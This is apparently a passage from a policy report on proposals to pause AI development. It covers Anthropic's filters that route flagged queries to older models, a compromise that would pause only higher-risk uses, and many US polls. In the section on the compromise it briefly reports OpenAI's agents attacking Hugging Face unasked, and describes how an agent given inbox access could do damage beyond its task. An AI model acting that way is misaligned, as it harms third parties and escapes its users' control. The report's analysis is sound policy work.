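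When someone asks Fable about a sensitive topic, a filter can send the question to a weaker model, which answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cybersecurity questions usually go to an older model called Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. The safeguards seem to have little effect on performance elsewhere. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

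The arrangement began in spring 2026, when Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for its first Mythos model and gave only a handful of organisations access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a public version less than three months later. Anthropic had deliberately made the filters too sensitive so that it could release the model quickly. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

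Even a filter that triggers in only 4% of sessions can affect many innocent people, because so few users are dangerous. If 10 out of 10 million sessions were by people planning an attack, the filter would interrupt 400,000 sessions, at least 399,990 of them harmless. Biologists had good reason to complain. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

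This is already a working version of "hold back the higher-risk uses". Access depends directly on the request and the customer, whereas classification under the AI Act depends on the purpose stated in the provider's documents. The rules can also change within days. But Anthropic writes them, decides who qualifies and can loosen the filters when customers object. The filters cover attacks and weapons, so they would not protect a job applicant whom the model ranked unfairly. They also work only on the copies that Anthropic runs, so someone who stole the weights would have the unrestricted model. In late November Anthropic found its filters inadequate for more capable models, so it paused general releases.

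### Pausing only the higher-risk uses

A compromise between a full pause and no pause would let general uses of AI proceed and hold back higher-risk ones until somebody has shown that the safeguards work. People could keep using AI to write, translate and search, but parole boards and employers would have to wait to use it in their decisions. Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which the safer sectors adopt a technology first, gives this approach some theoretical support.

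The biggest advantage of pausing particular higher-risk uses is that the condition for ending the pause can be specific. Nobody knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe, but an auditor can measure whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently. If the tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 similarly qualified women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. American regulators have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. The company could fix the tool, test it again and sell it, while a tool for parole or medical care remained paused.

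The compromise also works without China's participation. A country can forbid its courts and banks to use an AI system, wherever the system's developers live, without falling behind in a race to build stronger models.

Delaying a use of AI can also be risky. The AI Act's high-risk list includes software that decides which emergency calls need the fastest response. If such software is quicker and more accurate than an overworked dispatcher, people could die while regulators decide whether to approve it. Human recruiters and parole boards are biased too. A fair test would compare the system with the people it replaces, and regulators would need to allow supervised trials to collect the evidence. Banning systems already in use would be disruptive, since banks have scored borrowers by computer for decades, so a pause would probably have to start with new systems.

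Rules on higher-risk uses are harder to enforce than a halt on development, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, but any employer can paste CVs into a chatbot and ask it to rank them. Regulators could require the chatbot's provider to detect and refuse such requests, but the provider would have to read what customers write, and users can disguise a request for a ranking as a request for summaries.

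A more serious gap in the compromise is that some harm comes from things nobody asked the AI to do. No customer asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, for example. A list of forbidden uses wouldn't have stopped any of the incidents of 2026, and the AI Act's high-risk rules generally don't cover research and testing before a system goes on sale. A general use can go wrong in the same way. Someone who asks an AI agent to tidy an inbox gives it access to emails, passwords and the internet, which is enough for a misaligned model to do damage far beyond the inbox.

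Lawmakers could narrow the gap by treating some activities inside AI companies as higher-risk uses. Using a new model to design its successor is an obvious candidate, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is in effect a temporary hold on that use. The model would still have to pass tests of its abilities before the company gave it internet access or offered it to the public for "general" tasks. These additions would extend the compromise's restrictions to part of AI development. Without them, it would protect people from bad decisions about jobs, loans and parole but do little about the dangers that led people to propose a pause on frontier models.

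## Does the public want a pause?

Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly, but far fewer choose a full stop when a poll offers both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from late September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down drew 47%, and stopping work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" drew 30%. The other 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also reported a preference for slowing development over stopping it.

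Earlier that month, however, 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar proposal, which would stop advanced development until a new regulator was ready. The pollsters asked different questions, and the wording explains most of the gap, since Americans are very unlikely to have changed their minds that much in three weeks.

### The main polls

Some of these polls come from organisations with no stake in the answer, and others from campaigners. Quinnipiac is a university, and AP-NORC is a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026) reported AP-NORC's latest results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Verasight, a polling firm, paid for its own survey for *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*.

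The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, sponsored Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, produced *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Just Capital, which studies what the public expects of companies, produced *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). The survey Common Dreams reported on the Sanders–Casar proposal was run by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm.

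| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Rate several approaches, including an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support the pause |
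| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Choose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Same sample | Choose the same ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Just Capital | 18 August 2026 | 1,000 adults | Support or oppose pausing or slowing development to allow more careful evaluation of each model release | 72% support |
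| Data for Progress | Published 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Choose among four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety "can be evaluated", 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

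The AI Policy Institute calls its option a ban, but it is a pause because it would end once research proved the systems safe. Support for some kind of halt therefore runs from 21% to 72%. These pollsters report margins of error of about two to four points, so chance can't explain such a wide range.

### Why the answers differ so much

People in Quinnipiac's survey could say they wanted companies to slow down. In a yes-or-no question about a pause, the same people have to choose between a pause and no change. If all of Quinnipiac's 30% said yes to a pause, about four in five of the people who chose a slowdown would also have to say yes to reach the 68% that Data for Progress found. That is plausible if a pause is the only option for slowing development.

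Just Capital asked about pausing and slowing AI development in a single question, and 72% of respondents were in favour. That is close to the 77% in Quinnipiac's survey who favoured either slowing or stopping it. Just Capital then described its 72% as supporters of "a pause", although many of them may have wanted only a slowdown. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) described Quinnipiac's result more carefully, as nearly eight in ten people favouring slowing or stopping.

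Bryson Gillette's survey let people support more than one approach. Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause, so at least a third of the sample must have backed both. That overlap makes sense if people were saying which measures they could accept, but it doesn't show which one they would choose.

The alternative offered affects support for a ban even more than the wording does. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% supported the same temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when it was mandatory standards. The effect was smaller for a ban on local data centers, which 57% supported when the alternative was data centers without AI rules and 38% when it was data centers with guardrails. Many people apparently choose a ban to avoid having no rules.

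However, the standards in that question were an attractive alternative to the ban. They would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, which is much of what a pause is supposed to achieve, without the delay. A voter who doubted that such standards would work might choose the ban instead, so the 66% measures support for standards that work.

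Most of the questions also attach a condition to the pause, which makes it harder to oppose. Opposing a pause "until safety is proven" can feel like supporting unsafe AI. People don't seem to pay much attention to how demanding the condition is. Verasight asked about a pause until stronger regulations were in place, and 67% favoured it. Bryson Gillette asked about a pause until somebody proved advanced AI safe, which is much harder to achieve, and 64% favoured it. The two surveys differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the public has no settled view on how long a pause should last.

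Support also rises when the question is about very powerful systems. Bryson Gillette asked respondents about two levels of AI. For AI as good as skilled human experts, 56% said companies should never build it or should build it only after confirming that they can control it. For superhuman AI, 64% said so, including 30% who said companies should never build it. Before asking, the firm told respondents that AI might move from the first level to the second within months or even weeks, which would have given them more reason than usual to want a pause.

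The AI Policy Institute got its highest figure on this subject, 82%, by asking people whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them, so this format usually produces higher figures than a choice between two policies. Data for Progress combined a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence in one question, so a voter who liked only the ban might still have said yes.

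Sponsorship explains less of the difference between polls than one might expect. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause, but its figure is three points lower than that of Verasight, which has no obvious interest in the result.

The type of sample probably matters more for small groups than for the overall figures. AP-NORC selects its panel at random. Just Capital and the AI Policy Institute surveyed people who had volunteered to take online surveys, then weighted the answers to resemble the population. Volunteers may spend more time online than other people, and some rush through the questions. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to anyone who failed its attention checks. Just Capital said it couldn't calculate a sampling error.

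### Early tests of the wording

Pollsters were testing the effect of wording in April 2023, weeks after the open letter appeared. The polling company YouGov asked about the pause in three ways and found 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition. The research group Rethink Priorities then tried a more neutral version. It told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, whereas one of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 signing. Support fell to 51% and opposition rose to 25%, with 20% neutral.

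Rethink Priorities thought its neutral wording might explain the drop. But one of YouGov's three versions also included a short argument against the pause, and support was still 60%. Rethink Priorities also used a different pool of respondents, so the wording may account for only part of the difference.

The group also warned that many people might be giving "pseudo-opinions", answers they make up on the spot when asked. A "not sure" option lets them avoid doing so. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the share choosing it reaches the high teens or low 20s in percentage terms on some AI questions. In Verasight's poll it was 17%, slightly more than the share who opposed the pause.

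### "Too fast" before and after the incidents

Opinion is much steadier on whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share who think so at 63% in February 2026. YouGov found 65% around the end of May, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In all four polls, hardly anyone said it was moving too slowly.

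YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers, while Pew and AP-NORC select people at random, but the type of sample seems to make little difference on this question. Offering a "not sure" option also seems to make little difference. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure and 19% said the pace was about right. AP-NORC's three main answers covered 99% of people, and 27% said the pace was about right. Evidently, most people who choose "not sure" would otherwise say the pace is about right or too slow.

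The lack of movement between the February and September polls is surprising, because in that time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, lab employees warned of extinction, and the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac likewise found that the share of people who expect AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, 53%, had barely changed since March. Public unease predates the recent warnings. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov survey in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

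People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily share the fears of those who proposed the pause. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Just Capital asked supporters of a pause what they most wanted companies to address during it. Data privacy and security came first with 21%, just ahead of safety and loss of control with 20%. Another 16% named accuracy, and 23% didn't name anything specific.

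### When the question mentions China

Most of the questions above leave out the downsides of a pause. Just Capital asked separately about five. The loss of American technological or military dominance worried people most, with 40% calling it a major problem. Difficulty getting foreign companies to cooperate followed at 35%, and stronger competition from Chinese models at 33%. Fewer people said the same of job losses at AI companies and the firms that build their infrastructure (30%) or a broader economic downturn (26%).

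Opponents of a pause worried far more. Among them, 55% called lost dominance a major problem and 54% said the same about Chinese competition.

Some people support a pause even though they expect it to cause problems. If 72% support pausing or slowing AI development and 40% call losing U.S. dominance a major problem, at least 12% must hold both views. But Just Capital didn't ask supporters whether they would still want a pause if the United States lost its lead.

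Other pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead of China, with very different results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. As reported, only the fast option mentioned China, so a voter could choose caution without agreeing to fall behind.

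The research company Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if a country such as China took the lead. Of those asked, 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development.

Voters react differently when losing the lead is only a possibility. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in April 2026 supported stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. TIME reported an earlier poll in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation. That poll's wording made the race sound reckless. Public First's wording had the opposite slant, presenting caution as surrender.

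The clearest measure of how concern about China affects support for fast AI development comes from a poll sponsored by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group with its own political aims. The poll asked the same people twice. At first, 19% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. That rose to 33% after they had considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, but two-thirds still didn't choose the fastest course.

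Support for fast AI development falls when the question mentions a downside. In a May 2025 Harris poll, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), only 23% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI quickly if that meant making mistakes along the way.

Quinnipiac found that 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal pointed out that these results don't show how people rank safety against staying ahead of China. The AP-NORC survey gives some indication. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

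Most Americans therefore seem to value control over winning, as long as they don't have to give up the lead entirely. But the China questions are about speed and regulation, not a full stop. A full stop would probably shrink the United States' lead more than stricter rules would, so support for stopping might fall further if a pollster mentioned that.

### Do people who use AI every day want a pause most?

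In Just Capital's survey, 78% of people who used AI daily supported pausing or slowing its development, compared with roughly 59% of people who rarely or never used it. Support was also 78% among people who used AI a few times a week, but only 29% of them strongly supported a pause or slowdown, compared with 49% of daily users.

The people who use AI most are also the keenest to pause its development, perhaps because a pause would let them keep the models they already use. Just Capital's question also promised a more careful evaluation of each new model, which someone who relies on a chatbot at work might welcome. Among daily users, 72% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, compared with 55% of all respondents.

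A good part of the gap comes from people who were unsure about a pause. They made up about a fifth of those who rarely or never used AI, compared with 6% or 7% of daily users. Among people who took a side, about 83% of daily users and 74% of those who rarely or never used it supported a pause, which cuts the gap from about 19 points to about 9.

Daily users were also more likely than average to call each of the five downsides a major problem. On Chinese competition, 46% of them did so, compared with 33% overall. Perhaps they had thought more about AI, including both its benefits and its harms. But the same pattern would appear if some of them chose strong answers throughout, a known problem in online surveys.

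The Future of Life Institute's survey from a year earlier suggests the opposite. Among daily AI users in Bryson Gillette's survey, 39% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest figures for any group. An immediate pause wasn't among their three favourite approaches, which were all forms of regulation, but it ranked second among people who had never used AI tools or had tried them only once or twice.

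The two surveys don't flatly contradict each other, because Just Capital's question included slowing down, while Bryson Gillette's required a halt until somebody had proved the technology safe. Daily users may want closer checks on each new model but not a long pause. Their views may also have changed during a year in which AI agents became much more capable and did some alarming things.

Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI could already do and divided them into three groups by score. Among high scorers, 71% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of low scorers. The groups used AI about equally often, except that more low scorers had never tried it. By contrast, people who described themselves as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, and 46% of them supported it.

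Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. So heavy use doesn't seem to make people complacent. The stronger claim, that daily users favour a pause more than anyone else, comes from one day of online polling that combined support for pausing with support for slowing down.

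### Men and women, young and old

Women are more cautious about AI than men in nearly every poll that compares them. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. In Bryson Gillette's survey, an immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for women but not for men. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of men. Part of the reason may be that men care more about the United States leading in AI, which 50% of men and 36% of women called extremely or very important in a July 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026).

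Three polls suggest that older people are more cautious about AI, but the results differ on whether caution rises steadily with age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose steadily from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In the 2025 Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted AI development to slow down, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of the younger Generation Z. YouGov compared only two age groups and found that 28% of adults under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older people.

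But the Fox News poll of December 2025 found voters under 30 more inclined to caution than those 65 and over. This may be because one of the poll's options mentioned staying ahead of China. That option should appeal to older voters, since Pew found that people 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to think American leadership in AI highly important. When Fox News asked only about pace a few weeks later, older voters were again more likely than younger ones to say "too fast".

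That explanation is incomplete. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were more concerned than those 60 and over in AP-NORC's September poll, which asked about pace without mentioning China in the same question. Young adults may have become more worried over the summer, but one poll isn't enough to show that.

### A party gap that may be opening

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties on a pause. At the end of May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a five-point gap. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%, a 22-point gap.

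Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown between those two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two gaps came from different pollsters using different methods, which could explain part of the change. Democrats haven't always been the more suspicious party. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

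Party matters less when the question describes a specific condition or proposal. Data for Progress found majorities for the Sanders–Casar proposal among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%), although both sponsors are on the left. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans and Democrats were one percentage point apart on keeping companies from building AI smarter than humans until they can control it. A Republican who thinks the general pace of AI is fine may still want a limit on the most extreme form of AI.

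All these polls surveyed only Americans, which is a serious gap when so many proposals depend on other countries joining. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, by Ipsos, also covers other countries, and reports that 35% of Americans think AI's effect on society today is negative and 10% think it positive, while most see a mixture. But general attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to support for a pause. Someone in a country that imports its AI might like the technology and still be happy for American companies to stop, or dislike it and fear falling further behind.

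### Did these views move votes?

AI became a prominent issue before the November 2026 elections, mostly because of data centers. Claims Journal reported that rising electricity prices had turned voters against them and that many candidates in both parties were running against AI expansion. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 72% said they would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65% in March. A voter can oppose a data center because of an electricity bill without having any view on frontier models.

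Voters who wanted to pause AI development had few prominent politicians to vote for. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) described how possible Democratic presidential candidates responded to Sanders's idea. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centers but declined to comment on halting AI. Representative Ro Khanna backed a pause on data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Senator Chris Murphy's office referred Axios to an essay in which he dismissed talk of ethical AI as "whitewash". William Lawrence, the Michigan House candidate, was unusual in calling for a pause on both data centers and AI model development.

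Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. 31% approved of how Trump dealt with AI and 67% disapproved, which could have hurt his party. But those who disapproved may have planned to vote against Republicans anyway.

Many people may support a slowdown without caring enough about it to change their vote. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Worry has grown since then, and 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute in June 2026 that AI would become a more important political issue. They were predicting its importance to the country, though, not to their own vote.

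After Democrats won both houses of Congress, the newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and those funded by the AI industry did poorly. These results may encourage candidates to be bolder next time, but they are weak evidence about voters' views, because a campaign group can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

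## Which uses of AI does the public want restricted, and by what rules?

Many Americans use AI every day, but few want it to make decisions about them. In July 2026, the Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor surveyed 5,154 adults about the use of AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. According to Rutgers University, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in any of these cases without human supervision. Between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of the decision completely.

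Most of the others would accept AI as an assistant. As long as a person decides, 34% would let it help with hiring, but only 26% would let it help with parole. Including the few who would let AI make the final decision, fewer than 44% accept any role for it in hiring and fewer than 36% in parole. Having a person decide therefore makes AI acceptable to many people, but about half the public still wants no AI involved.

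People who would bar AI may not want to bar it forever. Respondents could say only that AI may decide, may assist or should stay out, so someone who would accept a parole tool after an independent audit could not say so. The respondents were online volunteers chosen to resemble the population, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between under 10% and about 50% is much too large for the sampling to matter.

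### From translation to insurance claims

Other surveys cover a wider range of uses. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults about medical tasks. Quinnipiac asked about policing, hiring, lending and insurance in April 2025, and about the military and the workplace in March 2026. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, gives Pew's 2018 figures on parole. The table ranks the uses by the gap between acceptance and rejection.

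| Use of AI | Survey | Accept | Reject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | Pew, June 2026 | 78% | 12% | +66 |
| Helping police identify suspects | Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 53% | 42% | +11 |
| Military surveillance | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 45% | 44% | +1 |
| Scoring the risk of people up for parole | Pew, 2018 | 42% | 56% | −14 |
| Selecting military targets | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 36% | 51% | −15 |
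| Diagnosis and treatment in one's own care | Pew, June 2026 | 30% | 60% | −30 |
| Screening job applications | Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 30% | 64% | −34 |
| Screening loan applications | Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 27% | 67% | −40 |
| Screening health insurance claims | Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 23% | 71% | −48 |
| Supervising one's own work | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 15% | 80% | −65 |

Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 74% of people in another Pew survey wanted AI to play a role in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime, which puts both uses near the top of a ranking by public support. Driving probably belongs in the lower half, because CBS News found that people were less comfortable with AI driving their taxis, doing their taxes or handling their finances than with uses that affect them less directly.

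The order of neighbouring uses in the ranking means little, because one pollster asked whether people were "comfortable" with a use and another asked whether they supported it. The 42% figure for parole dates from 2018, and comparing it with the 26% who would let AI assist with parole in 2026 doesn't show that support has collapsed. The 2018 question asked only whether a risk score was acceptable, while the Rutgers question offered assistance as one of three answers. The gap between translation and insurance claims is too large for differences in wording to explain.

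It is harder to tell whether the public wants AI restricted in education, because pollsters have mostly asked about its general effect there. In March 2026, 64% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. They could be more worried about pupils who let a chatbot write their essays than about how schools use AI.

### What explains the order?

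Within a single field, people tend to reject AI where a mistake would do the most damage. In healthcare, they support it less for diagnosis than for paperwork, and Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) found that 63% would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. People are also more likely to want to be told about AI use when the stakes are higher. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports Pew's finding that 81% want to know if AI helps make a diagnosis, compared with 56% if it schedules an appointment.

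Across fields, how much harm an error could do explains much less of what people accept. About twice as many people accept AI in identifying suspects as in screening loans, even though a wrong match by facial recognition can put an innocent person in jail and a rejected borrower can usually try another bank. Translation is the most popular use in the table, although a mistranslated dose can kill a patient. Axios reports that 66% don't want AI judging whether two people could fall in love, a use that poses little danger.

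**Having a human decide** makes a bigger difference. In Pew's survey, 78% of people would accept AI translating for a patient, but two-thirds of them want a human to do a final review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the tool alone.

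That preference can be rational, since a doctor may catch the tool's errors, but it can also lead to deaths. Suppose the tool finds 95 of 100 tumours, and a doctor who checks its work spots three that it missed but wrongly dismisses five that it found. Together they detect 93, two fewer than the tool would have found alone. A rule that requires human review can satisfy the public without making decisions better, particularly if the reviewer has only a few seconds for each case.

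Many people oppose some uses of AI even with human review. In Pew's survey, 46% wanted AI to play no part in decisions on insurance claims. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew finding that about two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help with hiring decisions.

Much of the remaining difference in public support may depend on who benefits. Translating a conversation helps the patient, while automated claims screening mainly saves the insurer money. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people accept facial recognition because they see it as protecting society rather than judging them personally. Facial recognition does judge individuals, but few people expect to be a suspect, whereas most have applied for a job or a loan and can easily imagine a machine turning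 them down.

People also seem to care whether they can disregard what an AI produces, as a patient can with a chatbot's answer but not with an insurer's refusal to pay. In the week before a May 2026 survey of 1,501 adults, more than a quarter had used AI for medical information, and as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Many people who want a doctor to check AI's work evidently don't check it themselves.

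Public support for a use of AI depends little on whether a company or the government runs the system. People are more accepting of AI use by the police than by banks, but most oppose letting the military use AI to choose targets, and Axios reports that 60% oppose giving AI a role in decisions about how to govern the country.

### Five qualities that predict acceptance

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested several of these explanations together in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. Each of 589 Americans judged 12 uses of AI picked at random from a list of 100. They ticked whether each use was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). AI that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31.

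The researchers then predicted each use's average rating from the share of people who had ticked each quality. For uses by organisations, the result was

rating ≈ 5.92 − 1.64*R* + 1.05*B* − 2.27*D* − 2.62*U* − 0.99*A*

where *R* is the share who called the use risky, *B* beneficial, *D* dishonest, *U* unnatural and *A* a threat to accountability. For AI that controls nuclear weapons, 94% ticked risky, 8% beneficial, 62% unnatural and 64% reduced accountability. The formula puts its rating at about 2.2 even before subtracting anything for dishonesty.

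A similar formula covering all 100 uses explained 91% of the differences in their ratings, compared with 70% for risk and benefit alone. This fits the survey evidence, in which severe errors explain only part of the ranking. Benefit most strongly influenced ratings of personal uses, but its effect on ratings of uses by organisations was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An employer who tells the public that a hiring tool saves time is therefore probably making the wrong argument. Reduced accountability mattered for uses by organisations but hardly at all for personal uses.

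The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a human decision-maker would raise a use's rating. If putting a named manager in charge cut the share of people who saw a threat to accountability from 60% to 20%, the predicted rating would rise by 0.4 points. That could move a use from slightly unacceptable to slightly acceptable, but it wouldn't be enough to make a more unpopular use acceptable.

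The 91% probably overstates how well the theory explains the ratings. The same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, so someone who disliked a use might have ticked "risky" to match. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted and rejected each use, the five qualities explained 47% of the differences. "Unnatural" may also be little more than another word for disapproval. Each use got only about 70 ratings, so the average for any one use is fairly uncertain.

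### Party, age and experience

Most people agree on whether AI should make decisions alone and whether it should judge job applicants, borrowers or patients with claims. They are closely divided on its use in security and in medicine generally. Yam and colleagues found that 37% of people expect AI in diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health, 36% expect it to make their health worse and 26% expect little difference.

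The table shows who was comfortable with four uses in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll.

| Use | Republicans | Democrats | Use AI very often | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying suspects | 66% | 45% | 64% | 44% |
| Screening job applications | 34% | 23% | 47% | 16% |
| Screening loan applications | 32% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Screening health insurance claims | 30% | 15% | 37% | 15% |

Republicans were more comfortable with every use, and the parties differed most over policing. But a majority of Republicans still rejected the other three uses. A majority of the heaviest AI users also rejected two of those three, and they split almost evenly on the third, job applications.

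In late 2024, the Rutgers researchers found Democrats more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, this had reversed, with 56% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats confident. Overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46%.

People may be judging the government as much as the technology. Joe Biden was president during the first survey, and Donald Trump, who has championed the AI industry, was president during the latest. Democrats and Republicans differ much less on regulation than on confidence in AI, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict rules. At least 13% of Republicans must both trust AI to serve the public and want the government to regulate it strictly.

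Age has no consistent effect. In 2025, 62% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, were comfortable with AI that helps police identify suspects, the highest share of any generation. A year later, 69% of Generation Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 24% supported it, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%. Younger people may see the police and the military differently, or they may have turned against AI since 2025.

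Pew's healthcare results suggest that young people have become more negative about AI. The share of adults under 30 who expect it to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Hispanic and Black adults also became more pessimistic over this period. Among people 65 and over, however, the share who expect AI to improve patients' health rose by 8 points to 42%.

Income matters at least as much as age. In Pew's survey, 55% of people with high incomes expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of those with low incomes. Poorer people may have more to fear from automated decisions about loans, claims and jobs, but they also use AI less, and the two effects are hard to separate. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 35% of people in households earning over $200,000 used AI very often, compared with 10% in households earning under $50,000.

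Eriksson and colleagues also found that people who use AI more are more willing to accept it in most roles. The link was weak, with general experience of AI accounting for only about 5% of the variation in acceptance. It is also unclear which comes first, since people who like AI are more likely to use it. The researchers suggest that use and acceptance each increase the other.

The national trend since 2024 doesn't fit that prediction. More people are using AI for their own purposes, but they are no happier for institutions to use it on them. The share of Americans who have tried a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in under two years, according to Rutgers. Over roughly the same period, openness to AI in one's own medical care fell from 52% to 42% in an Ohio State University poll cited in Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*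 (2025) also found that acceptance fell between two waves of a survey about the use of AI in decisions on loans, diagnosis, hiring and the release of prisoners.

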